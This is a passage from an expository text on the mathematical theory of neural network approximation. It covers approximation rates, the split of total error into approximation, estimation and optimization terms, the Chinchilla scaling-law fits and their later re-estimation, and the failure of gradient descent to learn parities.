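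For tame functions and greater depths, mathematicians may be unable to prove separations even where they exist. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions that are easy to compute and have polynomially bounded slopes. A proof that networks of polynomial size and some constant depth of six or more can't approximate one of these functions would also give a lower bound for threshold circuits. Proving such a bound would mean overcoming the natural-proofs barrier, a known obstacle in complexity theory. Telgarsky's theorem avoids this obstacle because, as *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) explains, the sawtooth makes essential use of real-valued inputs. The sawtooth works by folding an interval, and there is no interval to fold if the only inputs are 0 and 1. The shortage of separation theorems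 for tame functions is therefore weak evidence that depth doesn't help with them.

### Rates for whole classes

Let $K$ now be the set of functions on $[0,1]^d$ whose partial derivatives up to order $r$ are at most 1 in size. To approximate a function $f$ in $K$, Yarotsky lays a grid with spacing $1/M$ over the cube and, near each grid point, replaces $f$ by its Taylor polynomial of degree $r-1$, which has an error of order $M^{-r}$. He blends these polynomials with bump functions that add up to 1 everywhere, and computes all the products with the approximate multiplication. There are about $M^d$ grid points, and each needs a subnetwork of size $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the total is about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ parameters. The rate is $r/d$, apart from the logarithm.

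This is also the classical rate for polynomials and finite elements, as Mao and Xu (2026) note in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*. The "curse" in the title refers to the $d$ in the denominator.

Much deeper networks do better on the same class. Mao and Xu report a rate of $2r/d$ for ReLU networks of width $25d+31$ whose depth grows in proportion to $n$. According to *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019), Yarotsky proved a similar result in 2018, with rate $2/d$ for Lipschitz functions. The method packs many values of $f$ into the digits of a single weight, and successive layers extract them. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) calls this bit encoding.

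ReLU networks can't achieve a rate better than $2r/d$. To see why, suppose we place $M^d$ bumps on a grid, each with a height of order $M^{-r}$, the largest that the bounds on the derivatives allow. Any subset of the bumps gives a function in $K$, so a network that can approximate every such function with error below a third of the height can distinguish all $2^{M^d}$ subsets. But the VC dimension of a network with $n$ parameters, which is the largest number of points on which it can produce every pattern of high and low values, is at most about $n^2$. So $M^d$ is at most of order $n^2$, and the error is at least of order $M^{-r}$, or $n^{-2r/d}$. If the depth grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the bound on the VC dimension drops to $n$ times logarithms, and the best possible rate is $r/d$ up to logarithms.

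In 2020, DeVore and colleagues listed finding matching upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks on standard classes as an open question. The gap has since closed for these smoothness classes. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* that Siegel in 2023 and Yang in 2025 proved the upper bounds.

Barron's theorem of 1993 gives an error rate that seems not to depend on the dimension $d$. If the Fourier transform $\hat f$ of a function $f$ has a bounded first moment, $\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega\le C$, then one hidden layer of $W$ sigmoidal units can approximate $f$ with a root-mean-square error of order $W^{-1/2}$. The proof uses random sampling. Up to a constant, each such $f$ is an average of units of bounded size $B$ under some probability distribution over their weights. If we draw $W$ units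 at random from this distribution and average their outputs, the expected squared gap from $f$ at any input is the variance of one unit divided by $W$, so at most $B^2/W$. The same bound holds after averaging over inputs, so at least one draw has a root-mean-square error of at most $B/\sqrt{W}$. Mukherjee and Talukdar add that Makovoz improved the exponent in 1996 to $1/2+1/(2d)$, which hardly matters when $d$ is large.

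For ten variables and two derivatives, the rates compare as follows.

| Target class | Network | Rate | Rate for $d=10$, $r=2$ | Growth in $n$ for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ bounded derivatives | ReLU, depth of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $r/d$ | 0.2 | 100,000 times |
| $r$ bounded derivatives | ReLU, depth of order $n$ | $2r/d$ | 0.4 | 316 times |
| Barron's class | one hidden layer | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 100 times |

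The last row concerns different functions from the other two, so it doesn't show that shallow networks beat deep ones.

### Three parameters for every continuous function

All of these rates count parameters. Mao and Xu give an example in which that count loses its meaning:

$$g_\theta(x)=\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big),$$

where $\lfloor t\rfloor$ is $t$ rounded down to a whole number. With three parameters, this network approximates every continuous function on $[0,1]$ as closely as we like.

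For $x^2$, let $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_3=200$. Then $\lfloor200x\rfloor$ is the number $j$ of the cell that contains $x$, and the output on that cell is $\cos(\theta_2\cos j)$. The numbers $\cos0,\cos1,\dots,\cos200$ satisfy no linear relation with whole-number coefficients, so by a theorem of Kronecker we can choose $\theta_2$ to bring all the angles $\theta_2\cos j$ as close as we like, up to full turns, to any 201 given angles. If we choose angles whose cosines are $(j/200)^2$, the output is then close to the staircase from the proof with step units, and it approximates $x^2$ with an error of about 0.01.

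If each angle has to be right to about one part in a hundred, a random $\theta_2$ works with probability roughly $100^{-201}$, so we should expect to need a number with about 400 digits, or two for each cell. The table of values is still there, but it is now stored in the digits of one weight instead of in 200 units.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the history of such networks in *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*. Maiorov and Pinkus found the first in 1999, using an activation with no closed formula. Yarotsky gave a version with elementary activations in 2021, and in 2022 Zhang and colleagues gave an explicit fixed size, with width $36d(2d+1)$ and depth 11. Counting segments rules out such networks for ReLU, and Li and colleagues note a similar limit for the sigmoid and tanh. But bit encoding, a milder form of the same trick, does work with ReLU, so the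 rate $2r/d$ is open to the same suspicion.

### Counting bits

One fix is to measure a network's size by the number of bits needed to store it. Since $q$ bits can describe only $2^q$ different networks, every $f$ in $K$ has to be close to one of them. The *entropy number* $e_q(K)$ is the smallest radius at which $2^q$ balls cover $K$. No method that stores $q$ bits can have a worst-case error below $e_q(K)$, and a suitable choice of $2^q$ functions comes as close to it as we like. For functions with $r$ derivatives bounded in mean square, $e_q(K)$ is of order $q^{-r/d}$. So when we count bits, no method, including networks and polynomials, can have a rate exponent above $r/d$.

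Polynomials nearly reach the limit, because each of their coefficients needs only about $\log n$ bits. The very deep networks lose their advantage when size is counted in bits, because an error of $n^{-2r/d}$ takes at least on the order of $n^2$ bits, or about $n$ bits for each of the $n$ weights. Mao and Xu can guarantee this error only with $n^2$ bits per weight, which gives a rate of $2r/(3d)$ in bits, worse than that of polynomials. Their estimate allows for weights as large as $2^{Cn}$, and they note that a finer construction might do better. The true exponent for these networks therefore lies between $2r/(3d)$ and $r/d$.

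Barron's rate still holds when size is counted in bits, because shallow networks with about $\log n$ bits per weight almost reach the entropy number of the class. Mao and Xu conclude that the rate seems to escape the curse of dimensionality because of the class of functions, not the network. For the version of Barron's class built from ReLU units, the sharp rate is $1/2+3/(2d)$, the same as the classical rate $r/d$ for functions with $r=(d+3)/2$ derivatives. When $d=100$, this means more than 51 derivatives.

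That explains well why the rate can be so high, but it doesn't show that polynomials would do as well on Barron's class, because two classes can have the same entropy numbers and contain different functions. Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* that on many standard classes, fixed linear spaces such as polynomials give errors much larger than the entropy numbers. Choosing the units to suit $f$ can therefore help even when size is counted in bits. Adaptive finite elements also adjust to the target, so this advantage isn't unique to networks.

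The squaring network easily passes this test. Its weights and biases are all zero or powers of two up to sign, so a few bits are enough to store each one exactly. The same holds for the sawtooth. This is consistent with the entropy limit, which applies to the worst function in a class, so particular functions can need very few bits.

### Limiting the weights

Another repair keeps the parameter count but bounds every weight and bias by some $T$. Li and colleagues work out the exact exchange between size and weights for functions with $|f(x)-f(y)|\le|x-y|^\beta$, where $0<\beta\le1$. They fix the depth and use a special activation that joins a triangular wave to an exponential branch. Up to constant factors, the best worst-case error at width $W$ is

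$$\big[W^2\log(eWT)\big]^{-\beta/d},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \big[W^2B\big]^{-\beta/d}$$

if each weight has $B$ bits instead of a bound on its size. (The error is an average over the cube, not a maximum.) A network of fixed depth has about $W^2$ weights, so $W^2B$ is simply the total number of bits, and it appears with the classical exponent.

Large weights can thus replace units, but the benefit depends only on the logarithm of their size. At fixed width, an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $\log T$ of order $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$. For a Lipschitz function of two variables and an error of 0.01, the weights need roughly 10,000 digits. Even weights restricted to $-1$, $0$ and $1$ are enough for an error of order $W^{-2\beta/d}$.

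Fan and colleagues get an explicit bound for the uniform error by a different method. They label the cells of a grid with pairwise coprime whole numbers $p_1,p_2,\dots$. By the Chinese remainder theorem, there is a whole number whose remainder on division by each $p_j$ encodes the value of $f$ in cell $j$. The network uses this number as a weight. It has width $\max\{d,4\}$ and depth five, and for Lipschitz functions the logarithm of its largest weight is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-2d}\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

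Earlier in 2026, Liu and colleagues found good networks with the sigmoid and similar activations, but left open the best possible error for a given width and weight bound. The September 2026 result of Li and colleagues also partly answers this question. The formula above gives the best possible error for the special activation, and its lower bound holds for a wide range of others. The formula can't be the full answer for the usual activations, because at a fixed size their error stays positive however large the weights become. For ReLU at fixed depth, even unlimited weights improve the error only by a logarithmic factor.

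The squaring network also meets this restriction, because none of its weights exceeds 4, whatever the accuracy. Barron's rate holds under it too, since Mao and Xu need only a fixed bound on the sum of the output weights. For very deep networks, however, a bound on individual weights isn't much of a restriction, because fifty layers that each double a number have the same effect as one weight of $2^{50}$. The bound is meaningful only if one also limits the depth, as Li and colleagues do.

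### Choosing the weights continuously

A third repair is to require that the parameters depend continuously on $f$. In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved that, under this condition, no method with $n$ parameters has a rate above $r/d$ on functions with $r$ bounded derivatives. The theorem assumes nothing about how the parameters produce the approximation, so Yarotsky can apply it to networks directly.

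To see why, we place $n+1$ bumps side by side, each with a height $h$ of order $n^{-r/d}$, so that they still belong to the class. We multiply them by coefficients between $-1$ and $1$, at least one of which equals $1$ or $-1$. The lists of coefficients form the surface of a cube in $n+1$ dimensions, which is a sphere as far as continuity is concerned. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this sphere to lists of $n$ numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. So some sum $f$ of the multiplied bumps has the same parameters as $-f$, and therefore the same approximation. Since $f$ and $-f$ differ by $2h$ at the top of some bump, the approximation misses one of them by at least $h$.

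Yarotsky's network with rate $r/d$ meets the continuity requirement, since its Taylor coefficients vary continuously with $f$. The rate $2r/d$ can't be achieved under this requirement, and the network with three parameters violates it. In that network, a small change in $\theta_2$ alters the output only slightly, but two almost identical targets can require values of $\theta_2$ that are extremely far apart. DeVore and colleagues describe this instability in the choice of parameters as a consequence of *space filling*, in which a family of functions with few parameters passes close to everything in a large class.

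Cohen and colleagues argue for stability on practical grounds, because a computer starts from an inexact version of $f$ and rounds the parameters it finds. Strictly, this requires only that similar targets get similar approximations and that similar parameters give similar functions. Requiring the parameters to depend continuously on $f$ is a further condition, and sometimes an unnecessary one. For example, swapping two units makes the list of parameters jump but leaves the function unchanged. Yarotsky also notes that the best choice of weights is discontinuous in general, even for shallow networks. The theorem's continuity condition therefore excludes some methods that might work well.

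Cohen and colleagues nevertheless adopt the stronger condition in a quantitative form, requiring both the map from $f$ to the parameters and the map from the parameters to the approximation to have a bounded Lipschitz constant. If the error of such methods falls like $n^{-a}$, then the entropy numbers $e_n(K)$ fall at least that fast, so $n$ stable real parameters give no better rate than $n$ bits. Conversely, for root-mean-square error, $26n$ stable parameters achieve an error of at most $3e_n(K)$. Some stable method therefore reaches Barron's rate on Barron's class, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is a neural network.

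### Size from an algorithm

All three repairs still measure a function by the class it belongs to, which often greatly overestimates the size of the network it needs. Kratsios and colleagues compare $\sqrt x$ with a typical path of Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle. Both have about the same smoothness in the classical sense, so the classical theory assigns them networks of about the same size, even though anyone can compute $\sqrt x$ in a few steps.

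They therefore start from a circuit, a fixed sequence of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, division, roots and maxima. Given a circuit that computes $f$ to within $\varepsilon$, they replace each operation with a small piece of network and keep the wiring. By their theorem, the resulting network computes $f$ to within $2\varepsilon$, and the circuit determines bounds on the network's depth, width and number of nonzero parameters. Yarotsky's network for $x^2$ fits this pattern, since it repeats one simple step and keeps a running total.

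The main example Kratsios and colleagues give is computing the shortest distance between every pair of junctions in a road network with $k$ junctions. With ten junctions there are 45 possible roads, so the function has 45 inputs. It is Lipschitz, and the classical rate for Lipschitz functions of 45 variables is $1/45$, so a tenfold smaller error takes $10^{45}$ times as many parameters. But a standard algorithm computes all the distances in about $k^3=1{,}000$ steps, each of which replaces a distance with the length of a detour through a third junction if the detour is shorter. For fixed $k$, Kratsios and colleagues derive networks with on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ parameters for error $\varepsilon$. With ReLU, the number of parameters doesn't have to depend on $\varepsilon$, because $\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ holds exactly.

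Kratsios and colleagues conclude that approximation power is a baseline that nearly all architectures share, and that they should be compared on other things, such as stability and how well they train. That seems right for functions with a known algorithm. But we know of no circuit that maps a photograph to a name, so the theorem gives no estimate of the network size needed for that task. The theorem also gives only upper bounds, and an inefficient algorithm leads to a large network even when a small one exists.

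## Splitting the total error into three parts

The results so far describe the best network in a class. A trained network is rarely the best one, so its error is usually larger than the approximation error. The excess has two sources, and a short calculation separates them.

Let $R(g)=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,(g(x)-f(x))^2$ be the mean-square error of $g$, and let $\tilde g$ be the network that training returns. We compare it with two other members of the network class: $g^*$, which has the smallest $R$, and $\hat g$, which has the smallest loss $\mathcal L$ on the $N$ data points. (If no network attains the minimum, one that comes very close will do.) Inserting first $\hat g$ and then $g^*$ gives

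$$\begin{aligned}R(\tilde g)&=R(\hat g)+\big[R(\tilde g)-R(\hat g)\big]\\&=\underbrace{R(g^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\big[R(\hat g)-R(g^*)\big]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\big[R(\tilde g)-R(\hat g)\big]}_{\text{optimization}} .\end{aligned}$$

The *estimation error* arises because the loss on the data is only an estimate of $R$. It is never negative, since $\hat g$ belongs to the class and $g^*$ has the smallest $R$ in that class. The *optimization error* arises because training may not find the best fit to the data. It can have either sign, because $\hat g$ minimizes the loss on the data but not necessarily $R$.

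Noise in the observations adds a fourth term, which does not depend on the choice of network. If $y=f(x)+\text{noise}$, where the noise has mean zero at every $x$ and variance $s^2$, then the expected squared gap between $g(x)$ and a new observation $y$ is $R(g)+s^2$.

### A straight line for $x^2$

Take the class of straight lines $a+bx$, which is a network with no hidden layer, and let the inputs be evenly spread over $[0,1]$. The best line for $x^2$ is $x-\frac16$. To check this, let $q(x)=x^2-x+\frac16$ be the gap it leaves. Both $\int_0^1 q\,dx$ and $\int_0^1 xq\,dx$ are zero, so adding another line $\ell$ to $x-\frac16$ changes the mean-square error from $\int q^2$ to $\int q^2+\int\ell^2$, which is never smaller. The approximation error is therefore

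$$\int_0^1 q(x)^2\,dx=\int_0^1 x^2q(x)\,dx=\frac15-\frac14+\frac1{18}=\frac1{180}.$$

Now suppose the data are the squares of $0$, $1/2$ and $1$. The least-squares line through these three points is $x-\frac1{12}$. It differs from the best line by $\frac1{12}$ everywhere, so the estimation error is $\frac1{144}$. Suppose also that training stops too early, at the line $x$, whose mean-square error is $\frac1{30}$. Then

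$$\frac1{30}=\frac1{180}+\frac1{144}+\frac1{48},$$

and most of the error comes from the training. If training had stopped at $x-\frac1{10}$ instead, the total would have been $\frac1{100}$ and the optimization error $-\frac1{400}$. In that case stopping early would have helped, because the best fit to these three points lies too high.

If the inputs come only from $[0,\frac12]$, the best line is $\frac x2-\frac1{24}$ and the approximation error drops by a factor of sixteen, to $\frac1{2880}$, although neither the target nor the class has changed. The approximation error therefore depends on the distribution of inputs through the error measure. The uniform error over $[0,1]$ does not depend on this distribution, and the best line under it is $x-\frac18$, with error $\frac18$.

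In a mixed case, the data come from $[0,\frac12]$ but we need the network on all of $[0,1]$. With unlimited data from the left half, the best fit is $\frac x2-\frac1{24}$, and its mean-square error over $[0,1]$ is $\frac1{180}+\frac7{192}$, or about 0.042. The approximation error is still $\frac1{180}$. The other $\frac7{192}$ is estimation error, and more data from the left half will not reduce it.

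### From two terms to three

Around 1990, most researchers studied either how well networks approximate or how many data points they need to find the best network of a fixed size. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) and *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity* (Niyogi and Girosi, 1994) bounded the approximation error and the estimation error together. Both papers split the total error into only two terms because they assume that we can find the best fit to the data. Niyogi and Girosi acknowledge that gradient descent typically finds only a local minimum, and that finding even an approximate solution may be NP-hard, in which case an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added a third term, the optimization error.

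Barron describes the estimation error slightly differently, as a distance between the functions $g^*$ and $\hat g$ rather than a difference between their errors. The mean-square distance equals that difference for straight lines, as the example shows, but the two can differ for networks because the network class isn't a linear space.

The split itself is only bookkeeping, and it becomes useful once we can bound the terms. Suppose that the loss on the data is within $\omega$ of $R$ for every network in the class, and that training gets within $\rho$ of the smallest loss. Then

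$$R(\tilde g)\le\mathcal L(\tilde g)+\omega\le\mathcal L(\hat g)+\rho+\omega\le\mathcal L(g^*)+\rho+\omega\le R(g^*)+\rho+2\omega .$$

Niyogi and Girosi prove this with $\rho=0$. The estimation and optimization errors together are at most $2\omega+\rho$.

The bound $\omega$ has to hold for every network at once. For a single network fixed in advance, the loss on $N$ random data points is typically within order $N^{-1/2}$ of $R$. But we choose $\hat g$ because its loss on these particular points is small, so that loss tends to be lower than $R(\hat g)$. The size of this error depends on the class. E and colleagues report that the largest gap between the sample average and the true average is of order $N^{-1/d}$ over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, but of order $N^{-1/2}$ over Barron's class. With ten inputs ($d = 10$), making the gap ten times smaller takes $10^{10}$ times as many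 data points in the Lipschitz case and a hundred times as many in Barron's.

### What permits separate study

The approximation error $R(g^*)$ depends only on the target function, the network class and the error measure, so we can study it without considering the sample or the training algorithm. E and colleagues attribute it entirely to the choice of network class, which is correct once $f$ and $P$ are fixed.

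$R(g^*)$ is also a lower bound on the error of every network in the class, regardless of the data or training. Lower bounds from approximation theory therefore apply directly to trained networks. For example, no network with ten ReLU units in one hidden layer gets within 0.00103 of $x^2$ everywhere on $[0,1]$. The bound applies only to members of the class, though. If we know that $f$ lies between 0 and 1, we can clip a network's output to that range, as Barron does, and the result may have a smaller error than any network in the original class.

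Upper bounds don't carry over in this way, because a small approximation error doesn't limit the estimation error or the optimization error. If we replace the 100 in the earlier example $x^2+100\sin(2\pi x)$ with an adjustable parameter $\theta$, the approximation error for $x^2$ is zero. But every $\theta$ fits the data at $0$, $1/2$ and $1$ perfectly, and the mean-square error is $\theta^2/2$, which can be arbitrarily large. The estimation error isn't well defined here until we say which of these fits we mean.

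Niyogi and Girosi give the related example of sums of sine units with adjustable frequencies, which approximate continuous functions well but have infinite VC dimension, so no general bound on the estimation error is possible. In *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) prove the stronger result that ReLU networks approximate some target classes at a very fast rate in $n$, but no method can guarantee a comparably fast rate in $N$ for those classes.

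### Barron's balance between size and data

So we can study the approximation error separately, but we can't choose the size of a network by looking at it alone. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error and usually raises the estimation error. Barron shows how the two balance for one hidden layer of $W$ sigmoidal units and $N$ random observations. The expected mean-square error is at most a constant times

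$$\frac{C^2}{W}+\frac{Wd}{N}\log N ,$$

where $C$ is the bound on the Fourier moment of $f$ from Barron's approximation theorem, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. (Barron writes $n$ for the number of hidden units.)

The term $C^2/W$ comes from the approximation theorem. The other term comes from counting candidate networks. Barron allows each parameter only finitely many values, on a grid just fine enough to keep the approximation accurate. There are about $Wd$ parameters, and the number of values for each grows like a power of $N$, so the logarithm of the number of candidate networks is of order $Wd\log N$. Using $N$ observations to choose the best of $M$ candidates adds an error of order $(\log M)/N$.

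To find the best width, set the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero:

$$-\frac{C^2}{W^2}+\frac{d\log N}{N}=0,\qquad W=C\sqrt{\frac{N}{d\log N}} .$$

At this width the two terms are equal, and their sum is $2C\sqrt{(d\log N)/N}$. The numbers below assume $d=10$, $C=1$, a million observations and all hidden constants set to 1.

| Width $W$ | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
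| 10 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 85 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.138 | 0.139 |

The best network has 85 units and 1,021 parameters, roughly one for every thousand observations. With only 10,000 observations, the best width falls to about 10 units and the sum rises to 0.19.

The exponent of $N$ doesn't depend on $d$, but $C$ can. Barron warns that $C$ grows exponentially with $d$ for many functions, including many that depend only on the distance from a point. The bound is proportional to $C$, so if $C$ doubles, keeping the bound the same requires slightly more than four times as many observations. If $C$ doubles with every added input, ten more inputs require over a million times as many.

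Niyogi and Girosi find a different optimal width for networks of Gaussian bumps, called radial basis functions. Their estimation term is of order $\sqrt{(Wd\log(WN))/N}$, which is much larger than Barron's when both are small. The best width grows like $(N/(d\log N))^{1/3}$, where Barron's exponent is $1/2$. For the same million observations and with constants again set to 1, this gives about 29 units and a bound near 0.11. The main reason for the difference is their cruder bound on the estimation error, although the network and target class also differ from Barron's. Both results are upper bounds, and the width that minimizes an upper bound need not minimize the error itself. Niyogi and Girosi note that they know of no matching lower bounds. Neither formula is therefore a recommendation for how large to make a network.

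### Computing time as a second budget

Barron's estimator is the best of all the candidate networks. With a thousand grid values for each of the 1,021 parameters, there would be $10^{3063}$ candidates, too many for anyone to try them all. Bottou and Bousquet make the problem more realistic by including the optimization error. They choose the class, the number of data points to use and the training tolerance $\rho$ together, under limits on data and computing time. A larger class lowers the approximation error but takes longer to train. Using more data lowers the estimation error but takes more time, and a looser tolerance saves time but raises the optimization error.

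If data are scarce, we can train until $\rho$ is negligible, which leaves only approximation and estimation to balance. If time is scarce, it may be better to train less precisely on more data. Bottou and Bousquet compare gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, with *stochastic gradient descent*, which uses one random data point per step. The stochastic method is poor at minimizing the loss to high accuracy, but it reaches a given error on new data sooner. Under the least favourable estimation rate they consider, reducing the excess error by a factor of ten multiplies their bound on training time by more than 100 for gradient descent, but only by ten for the stochastic method. They hold the class fixed and leave out the approximation error, whereas approximation theory studies only that error. They also assume that the function depends linearly on its parameters, so the result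 doesn't extend directly to networks with hidden layers.

Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2020), in *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks*, bound all three errors for deep ReLU networks. In their simplest theorem, training consists of drawing $K$ random settings of the parameters and keeping the one with the smallest loss. For $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ and an average gap of 0.1, the approximation part of the theorem requires 82 hidden layers of 84 units, or 578,593 parameters. If we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, the estimation part requires more than two trillion data points, and the optimization part requires a $K$ with about 95 million digits. Yet the best straight line already has an average gap below 0.075. Beck and colleagues say that their rates are far from optimal, and present the complete analysis as the contribution. It shows that one can add up rigorous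 bounds on all three errors, but the sum gives almost no information about the error that a trained network will have.

### The Chinchilla formula

For large language models, researchers have gone the other way and fitted a formula with the shape of the split to measured losses. These models predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually follows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

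$$L(n,N)=E+\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{N^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of training tokens. (They write $N$ and $D$.) They derive this form from a split like the one above. $E$ stands for the loss of the ideal predictor, which is positive because text is not fully predictable. $A/n^\alpha$ stands for the approximation error, and $B/N^\beta$ for everything else. The fit gave $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

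In Barron's bound, a wider network eventually does worse on the same data, because the estimation term grows with $W$. In this formula, $B/N^\beta$ doesn't depend on $n$, so a larger model is always better for a given $N$. Training takes about $6nN$ arithmetic operations, and the only trade-off comes from the limit on computation, as in Bottou and Bousquet's case of scarce time. For a fixed product $nN$, the loss is smallest when $\alpha A/n^\alpha=\beta B/N^\beta$. Hoffmann and colleagues used their analysis to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computing budget.

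The published numbers were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from the colours of the points in a published figure, left out five outliers and repeated the fit. They obtained $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.348$ and $\beta=0.366$. One cause of the discrepancy was rounding. The other was an optimization error, because the program that fitted the five numbers stopped before it reached the best fit. It also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

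Putting the sizes of the two models into the formula, with the unrounded values, shows what changed.

| Model and fit | $E$ | $A/n^\alpha$ | $B/N^\beta$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 fit | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 fit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Gopher, 2024 fit | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |

For Chinchilla, the two totals differ by less than 3%, but from the 2022 fit to the 2024 fit the data term falls by almost half and $E$ rises. This affects the choice of model size. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the 2022 fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the 2024 fit implies about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues used a ratio of about 20, and their two other methods support it.

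The formula is still widely used. A survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), quotes the values from 2022, while *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) relies on the re-estimate and scales parameters and tokens equally. The formula has done less well at predicting the loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse the further one extrapolates to larger budgets. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits a separate curve in $N$ for each model size to the original data and gets a squared error about six times smaller, though separate curves also have more numbers to adjust. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of $n$ and $N$ interact. On one collection of runs, it roughly halves the error within the fitted range and cuts the error for larger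 models by two thirds. If the two effects interact, the loss doesn't split into a part due to size and a part due to data.

A formula could predict the total loss perfectly and still not measure the approximation error. Each training run gives only the total loss. To measure the approximation error of a network with 70 billion parameters, we would need the best network of that size, which nobody has. The fit separates the terms only by assuming that one depends on $n$ alone and the other on $N$ alone. If larger networks are harder to train well, the extra loss may end up in $A/n^\alpha$, although it is optimization error. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the best training settings for each pair of $n$ and $N$ before fitting, which should reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

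The data term combines estimation and optimization error by construction. Hoffmann and colleagues typically pass over the data only once, so $N$ determines both how much text the model sees and how many training steps it takes. They point out that they never obtain the best fit $\hat g$, so their split treats the gap between the trained network and $g^*$ as a single term. The constants also depend on how the model learns. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and finds that they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes for the same budget.

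The choice of runs can matter just as much. For the same Wikipedia text, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) obtains an $A$ of 4.26 million from one set of runs and 239 from another. A change in $\alpha$ can offset part of such a change in $A$. A more basic ambiguity arises if every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Then $N=20n$ and the formula becomes $E+A/n^\alpha+B'/n^\beta$, with $B'=B/20^\beta$. Swapping the last two terms doesn't change the predicted loss of any of these runs, so we can't tell from them which term belongs to the size of the network and which to the data.

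## Training: when a good network exists but is not found

The Chinchilla losses mix the effects of size, data and training. We can see training fail by itself when the target is the parity of a hidden subset of bits, because a small network can match this target exactly and a few data points determine it.

### The parity of 30 bits

The input $x$ is a string of 30 bits, and another string $v$ marks the hidden subset of those bits. The target is $\chi_v(x)=(-1)^{v\cdot x}$, which is $1$ if $x$ has an even number of ones in the subset and $-1$ if it has an odd number. When the subset has two bits, this is XOR with outputs $1$ and $-1$ in place of $0$ and $1$. There are $2^{30}$ possible subsets, about a billion.

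A network with one hidden layer computes any of these functions exactly. If $s$ is the number of ones in the subset and $k$ is the size of the subset, then

$$\chi_v(x)=1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)+\dots\pm4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-k+1),$$

because each new unit reverses the slope. Thirty units are enough for every subset, with 961 parameters in total. The approximation error is zero.

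Finding $v$ also requires few examples. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in the 30 unknown entries of $v$. With 40 random examples, the equations have a unique solution with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination finds it in tens of thousands of bit operations.

Gradient descent does much worse, for a reason that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turn into a theorem. To take the data out of the question completely, let the loss be an average over all $2^{30}$ inputs, $F_v(\theta)=\frac12\mathbb E\,(g_\theta(x)-\chi_v(x))^2$. Its gradient is

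$$\nabla F_v(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[g_\theta(x)\,\nabla g_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\chi_v(x)\,\nabla g_\theta(x)\big].$$

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. Two different parities are uncorrelated: some bit belongs to exactly one of the subsets, and flipping it changes the sign of their product, so the product averages to zero. By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations of any one function with all the parities add up to at most that function's mean square. Applying this to each coordinate of $\nabla g_\theta$ and averaging over the subsets gives

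$$\frac1{2^{30}}\sum_v\big\|\mathbb E[\chi_v\nabla g_\theta]\big\|^2\le\frac{G^2}{2^{30}},\qquad G^2=\mathbb E\,\|\nabla g_\theta(x)\|^2 .$$

So the variance of the gradient across candidate subsets is at most $G^2/2^{30}$, and the part of the gradient that depends on $v$ typically has length at most $2^{-15}G$, or about $0.00003\,G$. The bound holds for every setting of the parameters and every differentiable network, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help unless it makes $G$ enormous.

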